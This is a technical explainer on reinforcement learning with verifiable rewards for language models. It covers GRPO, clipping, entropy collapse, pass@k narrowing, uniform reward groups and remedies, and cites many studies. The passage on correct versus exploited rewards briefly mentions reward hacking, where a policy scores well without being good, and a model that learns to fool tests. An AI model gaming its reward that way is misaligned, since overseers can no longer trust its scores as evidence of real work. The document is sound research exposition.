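# Why reinforcement learning can improve a model and then collapse under correct rewards, and why self-play loses diversity

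## How reinforcement learning on checkable answers works, and what counts as collapse

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check, mainly in mathematics and code. The model attempts each problem several times, the program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, on competitive-programming tasks. The share of correct programs rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 training steps, then fell close to zero by step 200.

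*GRPO++*, Wolfe's practical guide to the field, describes RLVR and reinforcement learning from human feedback as much the same loop with different sources of reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second neural network trained on people's preferences supplies the score. RLVR doesn't need this learned judge, but it does need a known answer or tests. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, got much of their skill from RLVR.

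### One training step

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The model, viewed as this probability distribution, is called a policy. At the start of each training step, the software freezes a copy of the current policy and samples complete attempts, called rollouts, from it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the now standard algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), used 64 rollouts for each question. According to Wolfe, training for the open model Olmo 3 used 64 problems per step, with 8 rollouts each.

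The checker then extracts the final answer and compares it with the key, or runs the program against its tests. It returns 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

A reward of 1 means little on its own, since on an easy problem every rollout may earn it. Older methods trained a further network to predict the expected score and measured each attempt against the prediction. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with the others on the same problem. In a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

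$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the mean of the group's G rewards and σ is their standard deviation.

Suppose 2 of 8 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 instead of G, gives +1.62 and −0.54.) The eight advantages sum to zero. Correct answers get a larger advantage when they are rarer, so a single correct answer in eight would get +2.65. If all eight rewards are equal, every numerator is zero and so is the standard deviation, so implementations such as the one in *AgentMath* (2025) add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

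When the checker scores only the final answer, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. A pointless detour in a correct solution therefore gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

The update itself changes the model's weights so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative one less so. Sampling is expensive, and it is tempting to make several updates from one batch. After the first of them, though, the model is no longer the one that wrote the rollouts. The importance ratio keeps track of the gap:

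$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}$$

Here q is the problem, o_t is the token at position t, o_{<t} is everything before it, π_θ is the model under training and π_old is the frozen copy. A ratio of 1.2 means that the token has become 20% more probable since sampling. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, built their algorithm, PPO, around a clipped version of the ratio, and GRPO inherits it. Training maximizes the average over tokens of

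$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

where the clip function holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, with ε typically 0.2. Take a token from one of the correct rollouts above. Once its probability has risen by 20%, the clipped term stops growing, the minimum selects it, and this token exerts no further pull on the weights. For a token in a wrong rollout the push stops once the probability has fallen by 20%. The minimum matters when a token has moved the wrong way. If a token from a wrong rollout has become 30% *more* probable, the unclipped term is 1.3 × −0.58, about −0.75, and the clipped one about −0.69. The minimum takes the worse value, which still depends on the ratio, so the force that brings the token back down survives.

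Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with the clip at ε = 0.2, and −0.39 with neither clip nor penalty. The second average was negative because training on one task left the policy far worse than random. The simulator supplied the rewards in both cases, so oversized updates can ruin a policy even when the rewards are correct.

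*DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch. The ratio is then exactly 1 and the clip has no effect, as long as the sampling and training software compute the same probabilities.

GRPO as published has one more part, the KL penalty. It subtracts from the objective a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, between the current policy and a fixed reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it token by token as

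$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

which is zero where the two agree and positive elsewhere, and sets β to 0.04. The clip restrains what a single batch can do, while the penalty restrains drift over the whole run.

Many recent projects leave the penalty out. *AgentMath* does so to encourage exploration, and Wolfe's guide notes that a model learning to reason at length may have to move far from where it started. The penalty also hasn't reliably prevented collapse. Lin chained three 50-step runs, each starting from the end of the one before. Without a penalty, the runs finished at 6%, 75% and 22% correct; with a coefficient of 0.05, they finished at 7%, 10% and 8%. Lin attributes this to the penalty tying each new run to the damaged model it had started from. The penalty can also become the main force acting on the weights when rewards vanish,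 according to Manning's textbook chapter *Improving GRPO for reinforcement learning*.

### Measuring how much a model varies

Average reward measures how often a model is right, but much of the argument about collapse depends on two other quantities, which measure how much the model's attempts differ.

Policy entropy comes from the next-token distribution. At position t, with s_t standing for the problem and the text so far, the entropy is

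$$H_t = -\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)$$

summed over every possible token a. A model torn evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 there; one that puts 99% on the first has 0.06. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) gives the usual definition of the overall figure, an average of H_t over the tokens of each response y and then over responses and problems x:

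$$H = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H_t\right]$$

Near zero, the model writes almost the same thing every time.

Yu, Li and Wu (2026) point out in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* that this single entropy figure differs from the entropy of complete answers, and that it combines uncertainty inside correct solutions with uncertainty inside wrong ones. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six different objectives. One of them, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early on, yet the model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 36.0% before training to 71.0% at the end. Low entropy is therefore a symptom worth checking, but it doesn't prove that training has failed. High entropy can also be harmful. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes an "entropy explosion", in which the policy becomes so random that noise drowns out the learning signal.

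The other quantity, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice researchers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and use

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over problems. The group with 2 correct answers in 8 has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@4 of 79%. Pass@1 is simply average accuracy. At large k the measure approaches something else, the share of problems that the model can solve at all.

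Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. For example, if a model solves each of two test problems one time in ten, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@64 is 99.9%. If it always solves one and never the other after training, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@64 falls to 50%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) interprets whole pass@k curves in a similar way. If pass@1 rises while pass@k at large k stays near the base model's or falls below it, training has mostly moved probability among solutions the model could already find. If the trained model solves problems that the base model failed with the same large number of attempts, training has expanded the range of problems it can solve.

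### Correct rewards and exploited ones

A reward is correct if it matches the truth about every answer it scores. This definition excludes reward hacking, the most familiar way for reinforcement learning to go wrong, in which the policy finds outputs that score well without being good. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The remedy for reward hacking is a better reward.

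In some comparisons, using a checked reward seems to be enough to prevent collapse. *Beyond Binary* (2026) compared a code-writing model trained on a learned reward model's scores with two trained on the results of executing the code. The learned-reward run collapsed after about 190 steps, while the other two kept improving. In *Two is better than one* (2026), a small model trained on a reward signal it generated itself peaked at step 40 and then declined, while the same model trained on ground-truth rewards remained stable for all 200 steps.

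Lin's curve rules out the general conclusion, because the pass rate fell to zero and passing was what the training rewarded. A model that had learned to fool the tests would have kept collecting reward. In a collapse under a correct reward, reward and accuracy fall together rather than diverging as they do in reward hacking, and a better checker would not have helped.

Real checkers only approximate the ideal. String matching can reject a right answer in an unexpected format, and a test suite can let a faulty program through. Even with a perfect answer key, as Yu and colleagues stress, a reward of 1 certifies only the final answer, not the steps. A lucky guess after broken reasoning therefore earns the full reward without any error by the checker. The checker also scores only what the model writes, so a good solution that never appears among the rollouts earns nothing.

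In ordinary RLVR, people supply the problems, whereas in self-play the system generates its own opponents or problems. Self-play has two main forms. In the older form, which comes from games, a policy plays against a copy of itself or its earlier versions, and the rules determine who won. In the newer form, common with language models, a proposer writes problems and a solver attempts them. The same network often plays both roles, and the proposer typically gets the highest reward for problems that the solver gets right only some of the time. In both forms, a correct reward guarantees less than it does in ordinary RLVR, because a genuine win may show only that the policy beats this particular opponent, and a solver can answer every question correctly when the questions have become nearly identical.

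### Four outcomes that go by one name

Researchers use "collapse" for at least four different things that can happen to a training run, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The most dramatic form of collapse is a sudden crash. In one of the runs by Yu and colleagues, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and stayed near zero. (Their results table gives 72.8% for the earlier checkpoint, but the fall is very large either way.) Answers ran on until they hit the length limit, and the share that contained a final answer in the required box dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. The run used Clip-Cov, a training objective designed to prevent entropy loss. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly abrupt failure in a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning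 to call software tools. By the end, its typical output was a marker that opens a tool call followed immediately by a marker that ends the turn.

A crash may not recur when the run is repeated. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a Gemma 4 model's training accuracy fell to zero in one run, but a rerun with the same seeds had no problems. The study tested reward schemes for calibrating a model's confidence, so it is not a clean case of a correct reward. It is still a good reason to distrust any account of collapse based on a single run, and the crash in Yu and colleagues' study comes from one seed.

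Accuracy can also decline gradually instead of crashing. The second model that Hao and colleagues trained, Qwen3-1.7B, showed milder instability: it gained a little from reinforcement learning and could then slowly lose those gains. Lin's opening curve falls between this and a crash, with about 150 steps from peak to bottom. That curve also comes from one seed, and from REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than GRPO that doesn't normalize the advantage. But Lin also ran chains of ten 20-step runs on several seeds, with both algorithms. The model ended the chain at 20.7% correct with GRPO and 11.8% with REINFORCE, yet within each run the drop from peak to end was about 17 points with either algorithm. The damage can also outlast the run that caused it. Training for 20 more steps took the model to 81% from the step-50 checkpoint, but to zero from the step-150 checkpoint.

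Training collapse in the strict sense is a large and lasting fall in performance after a period of improvement in the same run. The fall can be sudden or gradual.

In a plateau, the model stops improving but keeps the ability it has. This can be harmless, because once every rollout is correct, the model has nothing left to learn from those problems. But accuracy can also stall well short of that point. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* reports that Clip-Higher, a popular change that raises the upper limit of the clip, prevents entropy from collapsing, but that training still plateaus later.

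The fourth outcome is narrowing, in which average accuracy keeps rising while the range of problems the model can solve shrinks. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found this pattern during RLVR training, as pass@1 rose and pass@256 fell. Yu and colleagues' figures are weaker evidence of the same pattern. GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 36.0% to 71.8%, while pass@64 fell from 94.8% to 93.0%. The drop in pass@64 amounts to nine problems in 500, on one seed, and in the 3-billion-parameter version pass@64 rose slightly, from 92.8% to 93.0%. The loss under GTPO is harder to attribute to chance. Pass@64 fell to 89.6% in the larger model and 85.6% in the smaller, while average accuracy in both ended well above its starting level.

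## Why rewarding correct answers narrows what a model tries

A problem often has more than one good answer. Two different programs can pass the same tests, and two different derivations can reach the same number. Even if the checker rewards both answers equally, training more quickly strengthens the one the model already gives more often. We can see why in a model with only three possible answers.

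### Two correct answers and one wrong one

Suppose a model gives the correct answer a with probability 0.30, the correct answer b with probability 0.10 and the wrong answer c with probability 0.60. Its average reward is 0.40. Measured against that average, a and b each have an advantage of +0.60, and c has −0.40. (GRPO would also divide all three by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the step but not its proportions.)

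Training doesn't act on these probabilities directly. The network computes a score z for each option, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The average reward is J = Σ π_j r_j, and its derivative with respect to one logit is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = \pi_i\,(r_i - J)$$

or probability times advantage. For a this comes to 0.30 × 0.60 = +0.18, for b to 0.10 × 0.60 = +0.06, and for c to 0.60 × −0.40 = −0.24. The probability enters because the model learns only from what it samples. Answer a turns up three times as often as b, so it collects three times as many pushes of the same size.

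After one update with a learning rate of 1, a has a probability of 0.383, b has 0.113 and c has 0.504. Both correct answers have become more likely, but a has gone from 3 to 3.4 times as likely as b. If training continues in small steps until 99% of the answers are correct, a ends near 95%, while b rises to about 12% and then falls to about 4%, below where it started. The probability of b falls even though its logit keeps rising, because the logit of a rises faster.

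Any mixture of a and b that leaves out c earns the full reward, so the lopsided result comes from the path training takes, not from its goal. In real training, chance adds to the imbalance. In a group of eight rollouts, b fails to appear 43% of the time, and then its logit gets no gradient.

A different update rule, the natural policy gradient, would raise a and b together and keep them at three to one, because it changes each logit by the learning rate times the advantage, without the probability factor. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* that language-model projects rarely use it because the second-order computation takes too long.

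### What decides whether entropy falls

Entropy in the example starts at 0.90, rises to about 0.98 when 58% of the answers are correct, and falls to 0.22 by the time 99% are. It rises at first because the wrong answer starts out as the most likely one, and moving probability away from it makes the distribution more even. During this rise, b is already becoming less likely relative to a, so someone watching only entropy would notice the narrowing late.

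Cui and colleagues give a general expression for the change in entropy after one update:

$$\Delta H(s) \approx -\eta\;\text{Cov}_{v\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big(\log\pi(v\mid s),\ \pi(v\mid s)\,A(s,v)\big)$$

Here, s is the problem and the text so far, v is a possible next token, η is the learning rate and A(s,v) is the advantage of choosing v. The covariance is positive when the update gives the largest logit increases to the tokens the model already favours. Because of the minus sign, entropy then falls.

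The derivation, which *CE-GPPO* (2025) sets out line by line, takes three steps. It treats entropy as a function of the logits and keeps only the first-order change. It then works out how entropy responds to each logit:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_v} = -\pi(v)\,\big(\log\pi(v) - \mathbb{E}[\log\pi]\big)$$

So raising the logit of an unusually likely token lowers entropy, while raising the logit of an unusually unlikely token increases it. Multiplying each token's effect by its actual logit change and summing gives the predicted change in entropy, which is the negative of the covariance. In the three-answer example, the covariance starts at −0.08, so the predicted rise in entropy is 0.08 for a learning rate of 1. The actual rise is 0.06. The covariance turns positive soon after answer a overtakes answer c.

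*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts token updates into four cases, by whether the token was likely or unlikely and whether it was rewarded or penalized. Entropy falls when a likely token is rewarded or an unlikely one is penalized, and rises in the other two cases. It collapses when the decreases keep outweighing the increases.

Pretrained models tend to be right where they are confident, so the covariance between an output's probability and its advantage is usually positive. In a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B with fresh rollouts for every update, Cui and colleagues found that this covariance stayed positive throughout and was highest on easy problems. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that fresh rollouts slow the loss of entropy but can't prevent it in a model that already suits the task.

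Yu and colleagues tested the formula on real runs by computing the covariance over the full vocabulary and comparing it with the entropy change between successive checkpoints. The formula predicted the change well, giving the right direction in 42 of 44 cases with a median error of 12.7%. Some remedies depend on a practical estimate of the covariance instead. Hao, Wang and colleagues, who attribute this estimate to Cui and colleagues, found that its correlation with the true change was at most 0.08 on three models. The two findings are compatible because the theorem compares alternative tokens at one position, whereas the estimate pools tokens from different positions and problems, as if entropy were the same everywhere in the batch.

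### The law that links entropy to accuracy

Cui and colleagues also trained 11 base models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code, with no entropy bonus or KL penalty. At the start of every run, entropy fell and accuracy rose steeply, and both then levelled off. Averaged over the 11 models, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800 the figures were 94% and 93%.

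One curve fitted these runs:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

R is accuracy on held-out problems, and H is the average token entropy. Here a and b are fitted constants, not the two answers above. The constant a sets how much accuracy the model gains as its entropy falls. When H reaches 0, e^H is 1, so accuracy can't exceed b − a.

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.7, the law gives an accuracy of 30% at an entropy of 0.69, 48% at 0.1, and 50% at zero. A model that has reached an entropy of 0.1 can therefore gain only two more percentage points, however long it trains.

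The law, fitted to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models, predicted the next 200 with an average error of 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in code. Its constants were about the same for three algorithms and varied smoothly with model size.

But this is weak evidence that entropy loss *causes* the ceiling. Two quantities that both change quickly and then level off will often fit a simple curve, even if neither causes the other. Cui and colleagues say the law may not be universal, since entropy behaved differently in projects that used other starting models or rollouts from other sources.

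A model can become more accurate without losing entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an adjustable entropy bonus that held entropy near its starting value. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, kept rising and passed that of the run without the bonus.

The law also predicts a plateau in the worst cases, where accuracy actually collapses. Accuracy on the curve can fall only if entropy rises, so a model that runs out of entropy should stop improving and stay where it is. The law can't explain Lin's run, in which the pass rate fell from 81% to almost zero, unless entropy rose sharply at the same time.

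### What speeds up the narrowing

Jin and colleagues varied the suspected causes one at a time on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using batches of 256 problems with 16 rollouts per problem. Their accuracy figures below average five mathematics benchmarks, with 64 attempts per problem.

With the usual clip bounds of 0.2, a token at 1% probability can rise only to 1.2% before the clip stops the increase, whereas a token at 90% would reach 100% before it hit the bound. The upper bound therefore mostly holds back rare tokens that turned out well, while the lower bound mostly protects rare tokens that turned out badly. With both bounds at 0.2, entropy ended at 0.018. Raising only the upper bound to 0.28 lifted final entropy to 0.539, and loosening only the lower bound to 0.28 cut it to 0.016. Removing the clip left entropy at 0.067, which suggests that the symmetric clip suppresses variety more than it protects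 it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same two opposing effects.

Rounding can also shift these bounds. Petrenko and colleagues examined training software that stores log-probabilities in bfloat16, a coarse 16-bit number format. The rounding errors go both ways, but exponentiating them makes the importance ratio too large on average. Rewarded tokens then reach the upper bound early and penalized ones reach the lower bound late, both of which reduce entropy. Keeping the model's outputs in full precision removes the bias.

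Final entropy fell from 0.118 with one update per batch of rollouts to 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. Accuracy barely changed (44.1%, 44.8% and 45.0%), but pass@64 fell from 74.4% to 73.2% and then 71.3%. With the higher upper bound, entropy tends to rise, and extra updates made it rise faster. Repeated updates therefore amplify whichever entropy trend is already present.

Similarity among training problems probably speeds up the narrowing, but the size of the training set mattered much more in experiments by Jin and colleagues. They grouped about 17,000 training problems into 1,000 clusters of similar ones, then compared subsets from the largest clusters with random subsets of the same size. Final entropy was 0.118 on the full set. With 2,538 problems, it was 0.087 for the clustered subset and 0.104 for the random one, and with 616 problems it was 0.024 and 0.029, respectively. With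 5,031 problems, however, the clustered subset had the higher entropy. The model trained on 616 clustered problems reached 45.1% accuracy, a point above the model trained on the full set, but its pass@64 was almost five points lower.

Rewarding a sampled token, by giving it a positive advantage, raises its probability and lowers that of every token the model didn't sample. Since the model mostly samples tokens that are already likely, those tokens become even more likely. Penalizing a sampled token lowers its probability and raises that of the others. Jin and colleagues trained one model only on tokens with zero or positive advantage and another only on tokens with zero or negative advantage. Entropy ended at 0.015 in the first and 0.884 in the second. Both models finished more than two points below ordinary GRPO with the same four updates per batch.

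### The remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is Clip-Higher, which raises the upper bound to 0.28. It comes from the 2025 training recipe DAPO. A token that starts at 1% probability and hits the bound in ten successive batches can reach 11.8%, compared with 6.2% under the old bound. Clip-Higher needs no extra computation, but it sets no target for entropy, which may keep rising. In Cui and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-32B, Clip-Higher raised accuracy from 21.8% to 35.6% on AIME 2024 but lowered it from 84.2% to 77.2% on MATH500. They also report that the method became unstable later in training.

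Two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, act on very few tokens, which they choose by a covariance score. A token's score is its log-probability minus the batch average, multiplied by its advantage minus the batch average. In the first training step on Qwen2.5-7B, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average score of 5.65, against 0.003 for all tokens. Clip-Cov drops 0.02% of the batch's tokens from the update, picked at random from those that score between 1 and 5. KL-Cov takes the highest-scoring tokens (0.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.02% for the 32-billion-parameter one) and adds a penalty for moving away from the policy that sampled them.

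On the smaller model, the reported average over seven benchmarks was 38.6% with GRPO, 40.4% with Clip-Cov and 40.6% with KL-Cov. On the larger model, the averages were 45.8%, 50.3% and 52.2%. Both methods need thresholds tuned for each model, and both depend on the pooled estimate that Hao, Wang and colleagues found to be very inaccurate. Selecting tokens carefully may not be necessary. Jin and colleagues dropped a small random share of positive-advantage tokens and got 44.9% accuracy, against 45.0% for Clip-Cov, though Clip-Cov kept more entropy and a higher pass@64. Clip-Cov also doesn't guarantee stable training, as the failed 7-billion-parameter run in Yu and colleagues' study showed.

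Jin and colleagues propose Positive-Advantage Reweighting, which multiplies the loss on every positive-advantage token by a weight between 0 and 1. In the entropy-guided form, the weight starts at 0, so the model first learns only from its mistakes. After each step, the weight falls by 0.05 if entropy is below a target of 0.2 and rises by 0.05 otherwise. This controls entropy much more tightly than Clip-Higher does, but someone has to choose the target, and the model learns less from its successes whenever the weight is low.

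The oldest remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds the policy's entropy, multiplied by a coefficient τ, to the objective. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows that this is equivalent to adding −τ log π to each option's reward, so rarer options get a larger bonus. With the bonus, the best policy in the three-answer example gives a and b equal probability, but the first step hardly changes. For b's logit to rise as fast as a's, τ would have to be about 2.5, and language-model projects use values hundreds of times smaller.

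A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at each position, most of them nonsense there, so a bonus for entropy, or variety in those choices, rewards the nonsense too. The usable range of coefficients for this bonus is narrow and varies between projects. Cui and colleagues found that 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, 0.005 held entropy steady without improving accuracy, and 0.01 made entropy explode. In Jin and colleagues' setup, 0.001 lessened the collapse, and 0.002 made entropy climb continuously late in training.

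An adaptive bonus partly avoids this by switching on only when entropy drops below a target and growing until entropy recovers. Accuracy still depends on the target, reaching 43.1% with a target of 0.2 and 45.4% with 0.37. A KL penalty toward the starting model also steadied entropy in Cui and colleagues' tests, but it reduced accuracy. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) restricts such a penalty to tokens the model already predicts with near certainty, and orders training problems by how much the model's final answers vary. It reports better results than earlier entropy methods at three model sizes.

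Some remedies for this narrowing can backfire. One group of methods gives larger advantages to tokens at positions where the model is uncertain, on the theory that exploration happens there. Hao, Wang and colleagues point out that entropy changes most at those positions, whether it is rising or falling. Once entropy has begun to fall, the larger advantages make it fall faster.

Jin and colleagues' results let us compare the main remedies on the same model and data. The last column shows performance on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, although all the training problems were in math.

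| Method | Final entropy | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics pass@64 | LiveCodeBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 12.4% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% | 7.9% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 5.9% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 7.9% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% | 7.6% |
| Positive-Advantage Reweighting, entropy-guided | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% | 6.9% |
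| Adaptive entropy bonus, target 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 6.3% |

All five remedies raise pass@64 above its value in the first row, and none changes average math accuracy by more than about a point and a half. Small gaps in pass@64 mean little, because solving one more AIME problem moves the five-benchmark average by two thirds of a point. Making one update per batch does about as well on pass@64 as most of the special methods.

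The coding column shows a drawback of the remedies that doesn't appear in the mathematics scores. The untrained model scored 3.6% on LiveCodeBench, and ordinary GRPO with four updates raised this to 12.4%. With every remedy, the model kept less than half of that gain. The reason is unclear and this is only one benchmark, but the result is evidence against treating high entropy as good in itself.

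### Does low entropy cause failure?

The GTPO runs in Yu and colleagues' study are the clearest evidence that low entropy alone is not enough to ruin a model. Entropy fell almost to zero within the first quarter of training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model finished at 71.0% on MATH500, within a point of ordinary GRPO, and the 3-billion-parameter model rose from 48.6% to 61.0%, compared with 63.8% for GRPO. The ranking of the six objectives by entropy did not match their ranking on any of the metrics.

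Models trained with GTPO lost variety in their solutions. Yu and colleagues grouped valid correct solutions by strategy and measured how many strategies each model still used effectively, compared with the untrained model. GTPO kept 83.7% at the smaller size and 85.9% at the larger, the lowest at each size, and it also had the lowest pass@64. Across objectives, models that kept more strategies tended to have a higher pass@64, although that comparison is based on only six models at one size and five at the other.

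Entropy is a poor guide partly because wrong answers tend to have more of it. In every trained model that Yu and colleagues compared, tokens in failed attempts had higher average entropy than tokens in successful ones. A fall in overall entropy could therefore mean either that the model has stopped making certain mistakes or that it has lost a second way to solve a problem.

Jin and colleagues' correlations fit this account. The rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy was 0.42 on AIME 2024 and between −0.15 and 0.09 on the other four mathematics benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench it was −0.89, so lower entropy went with better coding scores. Entropy correlated more consistently with pass@64 in mathematics, at 0.46 on MATH500, 0.59 on AMC 2023 and 0.57 on Minerva. Narrowing seems to affect the range of problems a model can solve more than its average score, though researchers still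 dispute whether reinforcement learning shrinks that range.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Petrenko and colleagues, who compared several algorithms and found that test accuracy rose with a model's total entropy over its training run. On AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps, Qwen3-8B did much worse with algorithms that lost entropy early, while runs that differed in entropy only near the end performed about the same. This is a correlation, and the algorithms differed in other ways. But early losses plausibly do more damage, since a model that stops trying alternatives at step 100 has many more steps in which to miss something than one that stops near the end. That would also explain why final entropy predicts so little.

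Low entropy alone can stop a model from improving and narrow the range of what it tries, but it doesn't make a working model fail. It can also make the rollouts for a problem so alike that they all earn the same reward. GRPO then has no differences in reward to learn from, and in self-play the proposer no longer gets the mixed results that earn it a reward.

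## When every attempt gets the same score

When a group's answers are all correct or all wrong, every GRPO advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the rewards even though the checker scored every answer accurately.

### How common uniform groups are

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all G attempts get the same score is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With eight rollouts per problem, the chance of a uniform group is 0.8% when the solve rate is 50%, 43% when it is 90%, and 92% when it is 99%. So as the solve rate rises above 50%, fewer groups give a training signal. The formula is symmetrical, so a problem that the model solves 1% of the time also gives a uniform group 92% of the time. Larger groups help little at these extremes. Sixteen rollouts lower the chance from 43% to 19% at a 90% solve rate, but only from 92% to 85% at 99%.

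The signal weakens before it disappears. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that a group with k correct answers contributes the gradient

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty. Here s̄₊ is the average direction in which the weights would have to move to make the correct answers more likely, and s̄₋ is the same for the wrong ones. The fraction in front is the standard deviation of the rewards. With eight rollouts it is 0.5 when four are correct, 0.33 when one or seven are, and 0 when none or all are.

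They also applied the first formula to Big-Math, which has 215,608 problems with solve rates from 64 attempts each by Llama-3.1-8B. On average, 44% of groups of eight would be uniform, and 17% of groups of 64. They assume that 11.2% of the problems would produce uniform groups at any size, because Llama solved them in none or all of its attempts. That share is probably too high, since a problem with a true solve rate of 1% has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts.

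Training logs show similar figures. In a GRPO run on the MATH dataset with groups of eight attempts, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found that the share of groups in which every attempt got the same score rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late.

### Can the uniform share predict a stalled run?

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, uses this share as a diagnostic. Its Advantage Collapse Rate is the fraction of groups in a batch whose rewards have a standard deviation below one millionth. Despite the name, it measures how often the training signal is missing, not a fall in performance.

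The study trained models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in 245 set-ups, combining five model sizes, seven levels of problem difficulty and seven group sizes. It compared the average rate over the first 100 steps with final accuracy on MATH500. The best-fitting line predicts a final accuracy of 51.4% minus 29.6 points times the rate, which gives 45% at a rate of 0.2 and 34% at a rate of 0.6. The correlation was −0.785, and the line accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy.

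Pooling the model sizes may make this prediction look more reliable than it is. Small models fail more often, so they tend to have both more uniform groups and lower final accuracy, whether or not the first causes the second. When the study varied only the sampling temperature, which controls how random the rollouts are, higher early rates of uniform groups mostly went with higher final accuracy. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the rate from 0.46 to 0.05 and final accuracy from 63.5% to 54.0%. A high early rate is a good reason to check whether the problems suit the model, but it doesn't establish that the run will end badly.

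### Restoring the signal

The best-known remedy is dynamic sampling, from *DAPO* (2025). It discards every group in which all or none of the answers are correct, and keeps sampling until mixed groups fill the batch. On Qwen2.5-32B, it raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any single part of the recipe. It was added last, so the gain might be different without the other parts.

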